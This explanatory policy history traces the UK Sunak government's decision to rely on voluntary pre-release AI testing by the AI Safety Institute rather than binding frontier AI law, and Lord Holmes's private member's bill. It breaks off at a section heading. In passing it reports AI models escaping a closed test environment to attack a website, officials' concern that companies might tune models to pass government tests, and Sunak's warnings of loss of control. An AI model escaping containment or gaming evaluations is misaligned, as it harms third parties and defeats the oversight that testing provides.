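# The Sunak government's decision against binding frontier AI legislation

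## Why Sunak's government chose not to legislate in 2023

On 26 October 2023, Conservative Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned that artificial intelligence could help terrorists build biological weapons and, in the most extreme case, escape human control. In the same speech he said Britain would not rush to regulate it. His government set up a state institute to test the most advanced models with their developers' consent, and introduced no AI bill before losing office in July 2024.

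The dispute was mainly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 these were large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text and can then write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. They are hard to legislate for because the same model can be put to uses with very different risks, such as summarising an article and giving medical advice. A government that wants to control the developers can impose binding legal requirements, which a court or regulator can enforce, or accept voluntary commitments, which are public promises that a developer may break without legal penalty. Sunak's government chose voluntary commitments for frontier AI, and it had prepared for that choice seven months earlier.

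### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023, Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, presented to Parliament the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a document that sets out government policy before any legislation). Her department, DSIT, proposed neither an AI law nor an AI regulator. Existing regulators (of medicines, finance, data protection and so on) would each apply five common principles in their own field, an arrangement usually called the sector-based approach. The principles were that AI systems should be safe, secure and robust; that how they work should be suitably open and explainable; that they should treat people fairly; that someone should oversee them and answer for them; and that people should be able to challenge a decision and obtain a remedy.

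Regulators had no legal obligation to follow the framework's principles. Ministers argued that rigid statutory requirements could hold back innovation and slow the government's response to later advances. "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation," Donelan wrote in the foreword. After a trial period, and when parliamentary time allowed, ministers expected to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, which meant considering them without having to reach any particular result. They would not add this duty if the framework worked well enough without it. Because the framework addressed uses of AI and not the technology itself, the duty would have applied to regulators, not to the companies building frontier models.

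DSIT consulted on the plan. The consultation page, the UK Government's *AI regulation* (2023), includes questions on the due-regard duty and on regulating foundation models, the large general models that other firms build products on. DSIT received 409 responses and did not publish its reply until February 2024.

### The Royal Society speech

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in the week before he hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he began his argument with the dangers. He warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from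 AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He said nobody needed to lose sleep over this now, and that some experts thought it would never happen, but that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act.

Sunak said in his speech that only the companies developing AI models were testing their safety, that these companies did not always understand what their models could become capable of, and that competition pushed them to build quickly. He argued that the country should therefore not rely on them "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. These arguments could have introduced a licensing law, but his next sentence was "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate."

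Sunak gave two reasons for not legislating. He held a presumption in favour of innovation as a point of principle, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". Instead, he proposed to improve the government's understanding of AI. The government had already put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, and he announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI), which would examine new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. He also wanted to work with other countries so that systems would be safe before their release. That implies pre-release testing, in which outsiders, here the government, examine a model before the public can use it. He said the companies had already trusted Britain with privileged access.

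The institute began work in November 2023. That month, Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee that it had three purposes: to evaluate frontier systems, to carry out and promote basic safety research, and to exchange information at home and abroad (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He put its budget at about £65 million a year for the rest of the decade, or about £400 million in total, provided that it continued to show its value. The institute is not a regulator, and it needed developers' agreement to access their models. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

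When Sunak took questions afterwards, he said, "I think first build the understanding," and proposed moving to something more practical "when we know exactly what we're dealing with", as City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reported. He was postponing regulation rather than rejecting it, but he gave no date and did not say how much understanding would be enough. Knowing "exactly" is a high standard, and regulators of medicines and banks do not wait to meet it.

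The government's own evidence made it hard to assume that less law would mean more innovation. In the white paper, ministers had reported concern across industry that the absence of cross-cutting AI rules created uncertainty, which could stifle innovation. Bathgate (2023) made the same complaint about the speech in *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses*, saying that firms had been asking for clarity and oversight. This is limited evidence of demand for frontier legislation, however. Ministers also recorded praise from industry for their light touch, and a business that wants to know how it may use AI is not necessarily asking for duties on the handful of companies that build frontier models.

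### A King's Speech without an AI bill

The next chance to legislate came twelve days later with the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament. Ministers write the speech, the monarch reads it out, and it lists the bills the government plans to pass. Governments can introduce other bills, but the listed ones get priority in Parliament's timetable, and time was short in November 2023. Andrew Henderson, a policy specialist at the law firm Pinsent Masons, pointed out that an election was likely within a year and that any bill unfinished when Parliament dissolved would be lost.

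The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2023* (2023) contains no AI bill. It mentions artificial intelligence by name only once, in a promise that Britain would continue to lead international discussions about safe development. DSIT's summary, the UK Government's *Science and Technology in the King’s Speech 2023* (2023), lists two digital bills carried over from the previous session: the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which gave the competition authority new powers over the largest technology firms, and the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. A new Automated Vehicles Bill covered self-driving cars. Ministers also promised a legal framework to encourage innovation in "machine learning", which the trade association techUK, in *The King’s Speech 2023, what does it mean for tech?* (2023), expected to amount to changes to the data protection bill.

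The omission went against the advice of MPs. In August *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the cross-party House of Commons committee that scrutinises DSIT, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the new session. The committee's Conservative chair, Greg Clark, called the bill's absence disappointing. In a statement in WiredGov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), he argued that this was the last opportunity to pass significant legislation before the election and probably before 2025. By then, he said, the European Union and the United States might have set the standards that everyone else followed, and it might be too late for Britain's approach to become the international one.

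Clark's modest bill would have enacted the white paper's due-regard duty and updated regulators' powers. It would not have obliged frontier developers to do anything, so the government cannot have rejected it because frontier models were too poorly understood. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, wanted more. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director there, said there could be "no substitute for legislation". According to Research Live's *UK risking being ‘left behind’ on AI regulation without new laws* (2023), he argued that existing safeguards did not properly protect people, that the government was weakening some of them, and that regulators could ignore the five principles.

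### Camrose's defence

Camrose defended the policy through the autumn. At a Financial Times conference in November, he said there would be no new AI law in the "short term" and that premature rules could stifle innovation without making anyone safer, as UKTN's *UK will not regulate AI in the 'short term'* reported. On 14 November he told the Lords that the government was "by no means anti legislation" and opposed only laws written before anyone fully understood the technology's implications (Hansard, 2023). In the same exchange, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether he was embarrassed that ministers seemed to give a higher priority to regulating London's pedicabs, which had a bill in the King's Speech, than to regulating AI, and Camrose replied that he was not.

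Camrose answered the charge that Britain had left AI unregulated by saying that data protection, human rights, competition and equality law applied to all of it. On 4 December he added that regulators were already using their powers, and cited the competition authority's review of foundation models. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, called the policy "masterly inactivity" in the exchange recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Camrose was right that AI was not unregulated, but the laws he named deal with how an organisation treats people, their data and its competitors. They offered the least protection against the dangers Sunak had opened his speech with, because they barely address whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or what its developer must do on discovering that it can.

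Camrose also insisted that British rules must be "highly interoperable" with other countries', so that companies would not face contradictory obligations. Browne had already warned that British firms would comply with American and European rules anyway in order to sell there, leaving the country with "external regulation and none of our own". In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Matthias Holweg, an Oxford professor of operations management, predicted that firms would look to the EU's AI Act as the global standard and that Britain's choice would hardly matter to most of them. If Holweg was right, Britain lost little by waiting, but it also protected little innovation, since firms would bear the cost of European rules in any case.

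One of Camrose's remarks fits poorly with the others. In late October he told a podcast that AI rules would have to come faster than the Online Safety Act, the law on harmful internet content that had taken about six years from conception to becoming law. PoliticsHome's *AI Minister Warns Regulation Must Move Faster Than Online Safety Bill* quotes him as wanting "very, very targeted regulation" whenever evidence called for it. That plan is coherent if Parliament can act quickly when the evidence arrives. But within a fortnight, the government presented the last King's Speech before the election without a bill that could have carried such rules.

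### What "we don't understand it yet" rules out

The government's main argument was that frontier AI was not yet understood well enough to regulate. This is a strong argument against one kind of law, the technical rule, which has to name the dangerous conduct and the remedy. If nobody knows which properties of a model are dangerous or which safeguards work, a statute that requires a particular safeguard, or a pass mark in a particular test, will probably require the wrong one. Camrose told the Lords committee that the knowledge and evidence needed for frontier AI rules did "not currently exist" anywhere in the world. He had earlier quoted to peers the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who compared regulating AI now to regulating commercial air travel in 1925.

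But some laws are designed to produce the missing knowledge. They can require developers to submit models for testing, report their own test results or disclose their training data before anyone has established how dangerous the models are. If anything, not knowing the danger is a reason to impose such duties. Sunak's own statements that developers should not mark their own homework and were under pressure to move fast also supported the case for them.

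Ministers had two chances to explain why a lack of evidence was also a reason not to impose duties of this sort. On 14 November Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who soon afterwards introduced his own AI bill, asked for a requirement that developers publish the data and intellectual property they train on. Camrose replied that leading companies had published their safety policies at the Secretary of State's request, that he hoped for a "race to the top", and that the government was still considering whether to put such practices into regulation. He did not say that too little was known. Two weeks later, when the Bishop of Leeds asked about mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, Camrose did cite the missing knowledge and evidence, but he did not explain why a duty that would help to supply the evidence had to wait for it. The bishop then asked whether the voluntary commitments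 were adequate. Camrose said that they allowed the government to test and adjust before it intervened, and that they secured the industry's cooperation. Lizzie Greenhalgh, DSIT's deputy director for AI regulation, added that AISI could start at once, whereas legislation takes time.

This is a decent case for voluntary testing, but it depends on companies cooperating and on the government legislating quickly if they don't. Greenhalgh's point supports testing before a law is in place, but it isn't an argument against also legislating. The bishop also asked what would happen if a company declined to implement the government's safety suggestions. Camrose answered that if the company was breaking no existing rule, its refusal would itself be evidence of a need to regulate, and quickly. But the company could release its model long before a new legal duty applied to it. By Camrose's own account,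 the previous big technology law had taken six years.

The government could have made a better case than it did, though the practical difficulties supported a short, flexible law more than no law. Even a bare duty to submit to testing needs a definition of the models it covers, a list of what the developer must hand over and a body competent to do the tests, and AISI was about a month old. A threshold written in 2023 might well have become outdated, and companies that had volunteered access might have become more guarded under compulsion. But Parliament often deals with such problems of drafting and timing by letting ministers revise the details later.

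Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the premise that we do not understand AI, arguing in the Oxford responses that it ignores a great deal of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. He also observed that legislators have often set down values first and applied them to later inventions, as with the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive and anti-discrimination laws. Even Camrose's claim that existing law covers AI supports this second point, since it depends on statutes written before large language models existed. Mittelstadt's first point is less decisive because the research he had in mind mostly concerns near-term harms such as bias and copyright infringement. Sunak was most uncertain about weapons and loss of control, and Mittelstadt's reply does not show that the science on those risks was ready.

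Camrose's standard of proof was also poorly suited to dangers of that kind. He told PoliticsHome that policymakers should act on "measurable, observable evidence" and not on a concern that something might happen. That is sensible for an ordinary product, because regulators can measure the harm it causes and respond. With a catastrophe, the first observable harm may be the one the rule was meant to prevent. Tests can provide evidence earlier, because they can reveal a model's dangerous abilities before anyone uses them. They were the best part of Sunak's plan, but they depended on developers continuing to give testers access.

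The wait to understand frontier AI has not ended. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, by then Prime Minister, read MPs a letter from AISI about companies that use AI to build their next models. The institute wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, according to the exchange published by the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also told Burnham that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. Much of this uncertainty is about systems that do not exist yet, so it does not show that three years of testing taught the government nothing. But frontier AI always means the newest models, and by the time anyone understands one generation,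 companies are building another. A government that waits to know exactly what it is dealing with may therefore wait indefinitely.

### Who decided, and what Sunak has said since

AI was a personal priority for Sunak. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former ministers' jobs, called him the "driving force" behind the Bletchley summit in its *Advice Letter* (2025) on his work for the AI company Anthropic. Donelan answered for the white paper and Camrose for the policy in Parliament. Greenhalgh was one of the responsible officials, and Matt Clifford represented Sunak in preparing the summit. Camrose said the AI Council, a panel of outside experts that the government disbanded in 2023, had played an "instrumental" part in the white paper. It is not clear who first proposed waiting, or whether anyone in Downing Street argued for a bill.

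Sunak met heads of AI firms, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, at a round table in May 2023. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher, thought his October speech sounded "curiously similar" to the views of big tech. Her observation about the speech's content is fair, but neither the similarity nor the meeting establishes that the companies secured the decision not to legislate.

Sunak has since become a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, according to ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi*, the official list of his appointments. Those posts became public in October 2025, after he had become a senior adviser to the bank Goldman Sachs in July. The Anthropic post is paid and part-time, and he told ACOBA that the money would go to The Richmond Project, a charity he founded with his wife. ACOBA barred him from lobbying the British government for Anthropic until July 2026, two years after he left office.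 It found no sign that he had taken any decision as Prime Minister in the hope of the job, but noted that some of his policies "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic". His former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, also took a paid post in external affairs at Anthropic (ACOBA, *Advice Letter*, 2025). These jobs are a reason for some caution with Sunak's later opinions on regulation, though they don't explain what the two men did in 2023.

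Sunak's opinions have hardened since 2023, when he said that the government did not yet know enough to write rules. In November 2025, a month after the announcement of his posts at Microsoft and Anthropic, he argued that the voluntary system worked. "The right thing to do here is not to regulate," he said, because companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who tested their models (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*).

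"I wish I had done more on it," Sunak said of his time in office in a 2026 interview with The House, a magazine about Parliament. Elliott's *Rishi Sunak On AI* makes clear that "it" meant preparing the country for the effect of AI on jobs and public services. In the same interview, Sunak worried that if Western publics continued to distrust AI, its benefits might be lost because governments would regulate or ban it.

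## The 2024 conditions for a binding law, and the record of voluntary testing

Sunak's government relied on promises from the AI companies instead of a law. The first came in May 2023, when Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let officials test their models before release. When he announced the deal in June as "early or priority access", his staff were still working out what the phrase meant, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

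Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which would have let them run and examine the models directly. The companies would not hand over their most valuable property. Officials dropped the request when it became clear that they could run their tests through a chat interface, but then they worried that the companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. As a compromise, the companies would keep no logs of the tests, and the testers would type nothing classified into the companies' computers. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, the testers would ask it about a harmless one that required the same skills.

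### What the companies agreed at Bletchley Park

Sunak widened the arrangement on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from that day's session, lists ten countries and the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk the day before but did not join this agreement.

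In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the statement on testing a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The text is weaker than that description. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests and accepted that new models should be assessed rigorously before and after deployment, but no company committed to handing over any particular model. The statement sets no deadline for access and no minimum time for testing, and it does not specify what testers may examine. It has no provision for companies that refuse to take part or ignore a dangerous result. It gives each government a role in testing models developed "within their countries", which for most of these companies meant the United States.

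The agreement was not binding, although UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) found this unclear on the day of the agreement. In an endorsement included in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

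The other promise concerned openness. Before the summit, Donelan wrote to Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking them to publish their safety policies. All seven did. Her department also issued a guide to nine good practices, including attacking one's own model to find its flaws and protecting its weights from theft. A published policy lets outsiders compare a company's actions with its commitments, but the company writes the policy and can change it.

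Asked at the closing press conference whether these promises were enough, Sunak said that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", but that they would have to rest on evidence from AISI's tests, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). In December Donelan told the Commons science committee that there would be no AI bill in that session of Parliament, and pointed to the testing agreement, according to UK Parliament's transcript. She also said that every government would have to legislate eventually.

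### The conditions of February 2024

On 6 February 2024, the UK Government replied to the consultation on its white paper and explained what "eventually" meant. It kept the sector-based approach for most AI. In Section 5.2, on "highly capable general-purpose AI", its term for frontier AI, the government conceded much of its critics' case.

A general-purpose model does not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, ministers wrote, and many regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules against its developers. The law tends to hold the business that uses the model responsible, even though that business may be unable to find or fix the fault. Ministers gave the example of a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool built on a foreign company's model. The tool discriminates because of the model's training data, but a rejected candidate's claim would probably be against the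 accountancy firm. Developers of the most capable systems "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities", they added, although those systems present some of the greatest potential risk. Two months earlier, Camrose had answered critics by listing the laws that already applied to AI.

Ministers also acknowledged that companies were competing intensely and that their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. Voluntary arrangements would become much harder to run if more firms began to build frontier AI systems. Ministers thought voluntary measures could prove too weak for the risk, in which case countries would want binding ones.

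But they would consider binding measures only if they had concluded all of the following:

1. Existing mitigations were no longer adequate.
2. The government had identified interventions that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
3. It was not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
4. It could not deal with the risks effectively through existing legal powers.
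5. It was confident that mandatory measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

The rules would cover only the few developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems. Ministers suggested identifying these systems by combining the computing power used in training with tests of what a model can do in risky fields. Developers might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks in prescribed ways, meet corporate governance standards or act against misuse. Ministers left open whether the state should ever be able to pause a model's development, and whether the law should apply to developers abroad. The second question was important because most of the companies at Bletchley were American.

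Ministers set conditions for a frontier AI law and deferred it, but did not reject one in principle. They wrote that every country would ultimately need AI legislation "once understanding of risk has matured", and described their paper as a pro-innovation case for targeted binding requirements. In the summary, the government promised to legislate once it was "confident that it is the right thing to do".

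The conditions did little to bind the government. Even if all five were met, ministers had promised only to consider a law. They set no standard for adequacy and no date for checking, and they would themselves judge whether the conditions were met, largely from test results that the public could not see. The fifth condition also required confidence in a law's effects before anyone had tried it, which is hard to obtain for any new kind of regulation.

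Ministers repeated their 2023 case against early rules and extended it to narrowly targeted ones. On the day of publication, Donelan told a Lords committee that "lurching towards legislation" could "bind our hands", Computer Weekly reported. Yet her department had just proposed "dynamic" thresholds, which would partly address this problem by letting the government change them as the technology advanced. It also promised an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost office in July.

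### The case for moving faster

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, welcomed the government's direction but objected to its pace. In *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson said the conditions were "extremely broadly defined", leaving the government with no clear target. They wanted ministers to say how they would determine whether companies were keeping their promises, and when they would next check. Whittlestone was then spending a day a week at DSIT as an expert adviser.

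Their central argument was that knowledge of AI will always be incomplete and that a law would probably take several years even if work on it began at once. They therefore proposed starting with the measures on which experts largely agreed. Companies would have to report large training runs and update the government on their risk assessments, and AISI would get a legal right of access to models. Without these requirements, they warned, officials might become too deferential to the companies whose goodwill they needed. TIME's account of the negotiations over model weights partly supports this warning, because officials came away believing that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them.

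Whittlestone and colleagues also acknowledged that rules on releasing frontier models could make it harder for new firms to compete with the largest ones, and they offered no simple solution.

Neither of the two parliamentary committees that reported in these months called for an immediate, comprehensive AI law. In its February 2024 report on large language models, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee agreed with the government that Parliament should not yet pass extensive primary legislation aimed solely at those models. But it disagreed with the government about testing. It called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and thought it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

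The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had called for a bill the previous August, but its *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published on 28 May during the election campaign, was more cautious. It said that the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient. It asked for the criteria that would trigger that decision, such as a level of computing power or a model's performance, and for quarterly reviews to Parliament of whether they had been met. This would have fixed the worst defect of the February conditions, which was that nobody outside government could tell when ministers had satisfied them.

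The committee's report cites an April 2024 Financial Times story that officials were "beginning to craft" AI legislation, which would probably limit the production of large language models. The government introduced no such bill. If the story is accurate, work on a law had begun within about two months of the February paper, which suggests that at least some officials did not regard the deferral as indefinite.

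### Which models the government tested

The voluntary system's first public test came on 17 April 2024, when Greg Clark asked Donelan in the Commons whether AISI had received access to the developers' forthcoming models, and whether they had made the changes it requested. She replied that the institute was testing models before and after deployment but would not give specifics, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release access, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which Clark chaired, said that the report, if true, would undermine the institute's mission, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused access. Clark repeated the demand in the committee's *We must fundamentally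 change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

Access then improved. *Jade Leung*, Perrigo's 2024 profile of AISI's chief technology officer, reported two completed pre-release tests, including one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By January 2025, TIME could name three models that AISI had tested before release: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The Gemini test found no significant new risks, according to two people who knew of it. AISI had tested 16 models in all by then. None of the three that TIME named came from Meta or xAI, which had both joined the Bletchley agreement.

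Google was the first company reported to have given access, and it also drew the most serious complaint. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other developers also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as AISI had taken part in testing. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. That August, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its word, as Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported. The signatories included Lord Browne, who had called the 2023 policy "masterly inactivity". Press reports at the time said that AISI had not received the model before its release.

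The parliamentarians had a good case that Google broke its Seoul promise on disclosure, which was fairly specific. It is harder to say that Google broke a promise by releasing the model without giving AISI access first, because the 2023 Bletchley statement was vague and never committed companies to submit every model. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, also reported campaigners' worry that Google was avoiding its commitments through a novel way of releasing models. If a promise applies at "release", a company can control when it takes effect by choosing what to call a release.

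The later record is better. In October 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the Labour government, told Parliament that AISI had tested over 30 models since it was founded, always with developers' voluntary cooperation (Hansard). Google DeepMind gave AISI Gemini 3 before release. But when an MP asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models, Narayan declined to answer, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Hansard). Donelan had given Clark much the same answer in 2024, so Parliament still had no way to check whether the system was working.

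AISI's greatest success came in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Security experts cited the findings widely. The institute says it now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Companies may cooperate more because good testing is useful to them than because of any pledge. Sunak repeated to the newspaper's interviewer that companies should not mark their own homework, but under the system he created, they still decide whether to submit their models for testing.

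### How the record compares with the conditions

The testing record best supports the third condition, a lack of confidence that "all relevant parties" would carry out voluntary measures effectively. The word "all" sets a demanding standard, and Google did not meet it with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ministers will not disclose how the other companies behaved. If that information were public, a minister could reasonably argue that Google's cooperation over Gemini 3 had restored confidence.

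The government partly conceded the fourth condition in 2024, when it wrote that existing law might not reach frontier developers effectively. Existing law clearly leaves a gap on access, because AISI has no legal power to demand a model. There is also little doubt that the second condition is met, at least for a law limited to testing and reporting. AISI has tested dozens of models, which answers the 2023 objection that nobody yet knew what to require. That objection is stronger against a law that prescribes particular safeguards.

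It is harder to tell whether existing mitigations have become inadequate. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was not strong enough to rule out all risks, and the institute does not certify any model as safe. Pre-release access may also fail to catch harm that occurs during a developer's own testing. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes how OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A check timed to the models' public release could have come too late. This is strong evidence that the mitigations of 2023 are incomplete, though a duty to submit models before release would not by itself prevent such incidents.

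The record does least to satisfy the fifth condition. A duty to submit models for testing should place little burden on companies that already do so voluntarily, and Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals binding safety requirements* found British start-ups calm about binding requirements in 2024. But ministers also required confidence that a law would *significantly* reduce risk, and AISI often publishes neither its results nor whether a developer acted on them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell how often testing has made a model safer. A reporting duty could provide it, but the 2024 conditions required ministers to be confident of the benefit before imposing one.

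## Lord Holmes's private member's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who specialises in technology policy, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords on 22 November 2023, while ministers were working out their conditions for an AI law. The King's Speech two weeks earlier had not included an AI bill. Holmes's was a private member's bill, which an individual MP or peer brings and which rarely becomes law without government support. Many such bills run out of time before anyone debates them, but his came near the top of the ballot, according to Chris Holmes' *Private Members’ Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence introduced in the House of Lords*.

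### What the nine clauses required

Clause 1 of UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* would have obliged the Secretary of State to create an AI Authority with eleven functions. These included making sure that other regulators took account of AI and treated it consistently, looking for areas that none of them covered, and reviewing whether the laws on product safety, privacy and consumer protection were adequate. The Authority would also have monitored AI risks across the economy and accredited independent auditors. The clause gave it no power to overrule another regulator or to license a model.

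Clause 2 lists the principles to which the Authority must have regard. It begins with the white paper's five and adds that businesses should be open about their AI and test it thoroughly, that AI should be "inclusive by design", and that any burden should be proportionate to its benefits. Holmes said that if the five principles were good enough for a white paper, they belonged in law. But his bill would have required only the new Authority to consider them, whereas the government's deferred plan would have required this of the existing regulators, which have the powers of enforcement.

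Clause 3 provides for regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which firms test new products on real customers. Under clause 4, any business that develops, deploys or uses AI would need a designated AI officer. Clause 5 would require anyone who trains AI to give the Authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and to assure it that they had informed consent. It would also require suppliers to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings" and businesses to allow audits by accredited auditors. The duties on suppliers and users are ungrammatical as drafted, because they appear in a list of things that "any person involved in training AI must" do.

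Clause 6 requires a long-term programme of public engagement, which Holmes thought was probably the most important part of the bill. The last three clauses deal with definitions, regulations and the bill's extent. Holmes deliberately defined AI broadly, and the definition covers most software that interprets data to make recommendations or decisions.

Businesses would have had none of these duties until ministers wrote the detailed regulations, and the bill set no deadline for writing them. Ministers could also have created offences and fines if both Houses approved. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (2023) warned that ministers could rewrite significant parts of the bill, including the Authority's functions and the principles, and even dissolve the Authority. A government that disliked the law could therefore have implemented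 it slowly and then undone most of it.

### What a recruiter and a frontier developer would have had to do

If ministers had written the regulations as the bill instructed, a recruitment firm that bought an AI tool to shortlist candidates would have needed an AI officer to ensure that it used the tool safely and without bias. The firm would also have had to let an accredited auditor examine its systems, warn its customers that its service involved AI, and let them refuse consent in advance.

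A recruitment firm's customers, however, are normally the employers who pay it, so the bill does not clearly entitle job applicants to any warning. Nor does it give rejected applicants a right to an explanation or an appeal, because "contestability and redress" appears only among the principles for the Authority. Yet Holmes's first example of someone failed by the existing system was a person disadvantaged by an AI shortlisting decision. Under the bill, an audit might have exposed a biased tool, and the Authority might have reported the gap in the law, but the applicant would have had no new body to complain to.

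A frontier developer such as OpenAI would also have had to appoint an AI officer, provide labels and undergo audits. Its heaviest duty would have been to list every work it used in training and show that each owner had agreed. A company that trains a model on much of the public internet would struggle to compile that list and could hardly prove every owner's consent. The bill softened this duty by letting ministers treat a failure to opt out as consent.

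Even if Parliament had passed it in full, the bill would not have required developers to submit models to AISI, or to anyone else, before release, so the voluntary testing system would have continued as before. The bill does not mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or thresholds of computing power, and it includes testing only as a principle for the Authority to consider. Ministers might have stretched the audit duty to cover unreleased models, but the text did not require them to.

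### The second reading

Peers debated the bill on 22 March 2024. Holmes argued that Parliament did not have to choose between heavy rules and none, because "right-sized regulation" attracts investment, according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024* (2024). As an example, he cited the sandbox that Britain created for financial technology in 2016, which well over 50 jurisdictions had since copied. Viscount Chandos, a Labour peer, added that a representative of the drug company Merck had told a Lords committee that the life sciences thrive in countries with strong regulation.

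These examples show that regulation and innovation can go together, but they are weaker evidence for this particular bill. A sandbox helps a firm bring a product to market under existing rules, so the popularity of sandboxes supports clause 3 much more than it supports compulsory AI officers or warnings.

Holmes had a better argument about timing. He asked what anyone would know in twelve months about consumer protection, intellectual property or labelling that they did not know already. Ministers already knew about biased hiring software, for example, and had described a case of it in their February paper.

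Baroness Twycross, speaking for Labour, supported AI regulation and welcomed the bill's principles but did not endorse its text, saying that her party remained "open-minded" about the solution. Lord Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, called the bill "a really good start" and wanted the government to adopt it. He thought the country would eventually need both general rules based on risk and specific ones for sectors such as finance.

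Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, supported the bill because of the danger of human extinction. He reported suspicions that the AI companies had captured Sunak and that ministers did not want to upset them while AISI was gaining access to their models. He also quoted a call by leading Western and Chinese scientists for governments to register models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Holmes's bill contained no such register and would have done little to reduce the danger that concerned Fairfax.

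Four other Conservatives had doubts about the bill or its emphasis. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, opposed an AI authority and feared that extensive rules would entrench the largest firms, although she wanted proper safety tests for the riskiest models. Lord Vaizey thought it too early for a new safety regulator. Lord Ranger did not believe a single authority could manage the technology, and said health warnings would not help build trust in it. Baroness Moyo supported the bill but worried that the Authority would come to treat innovation as a secondary aim.

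### Camrose's objections

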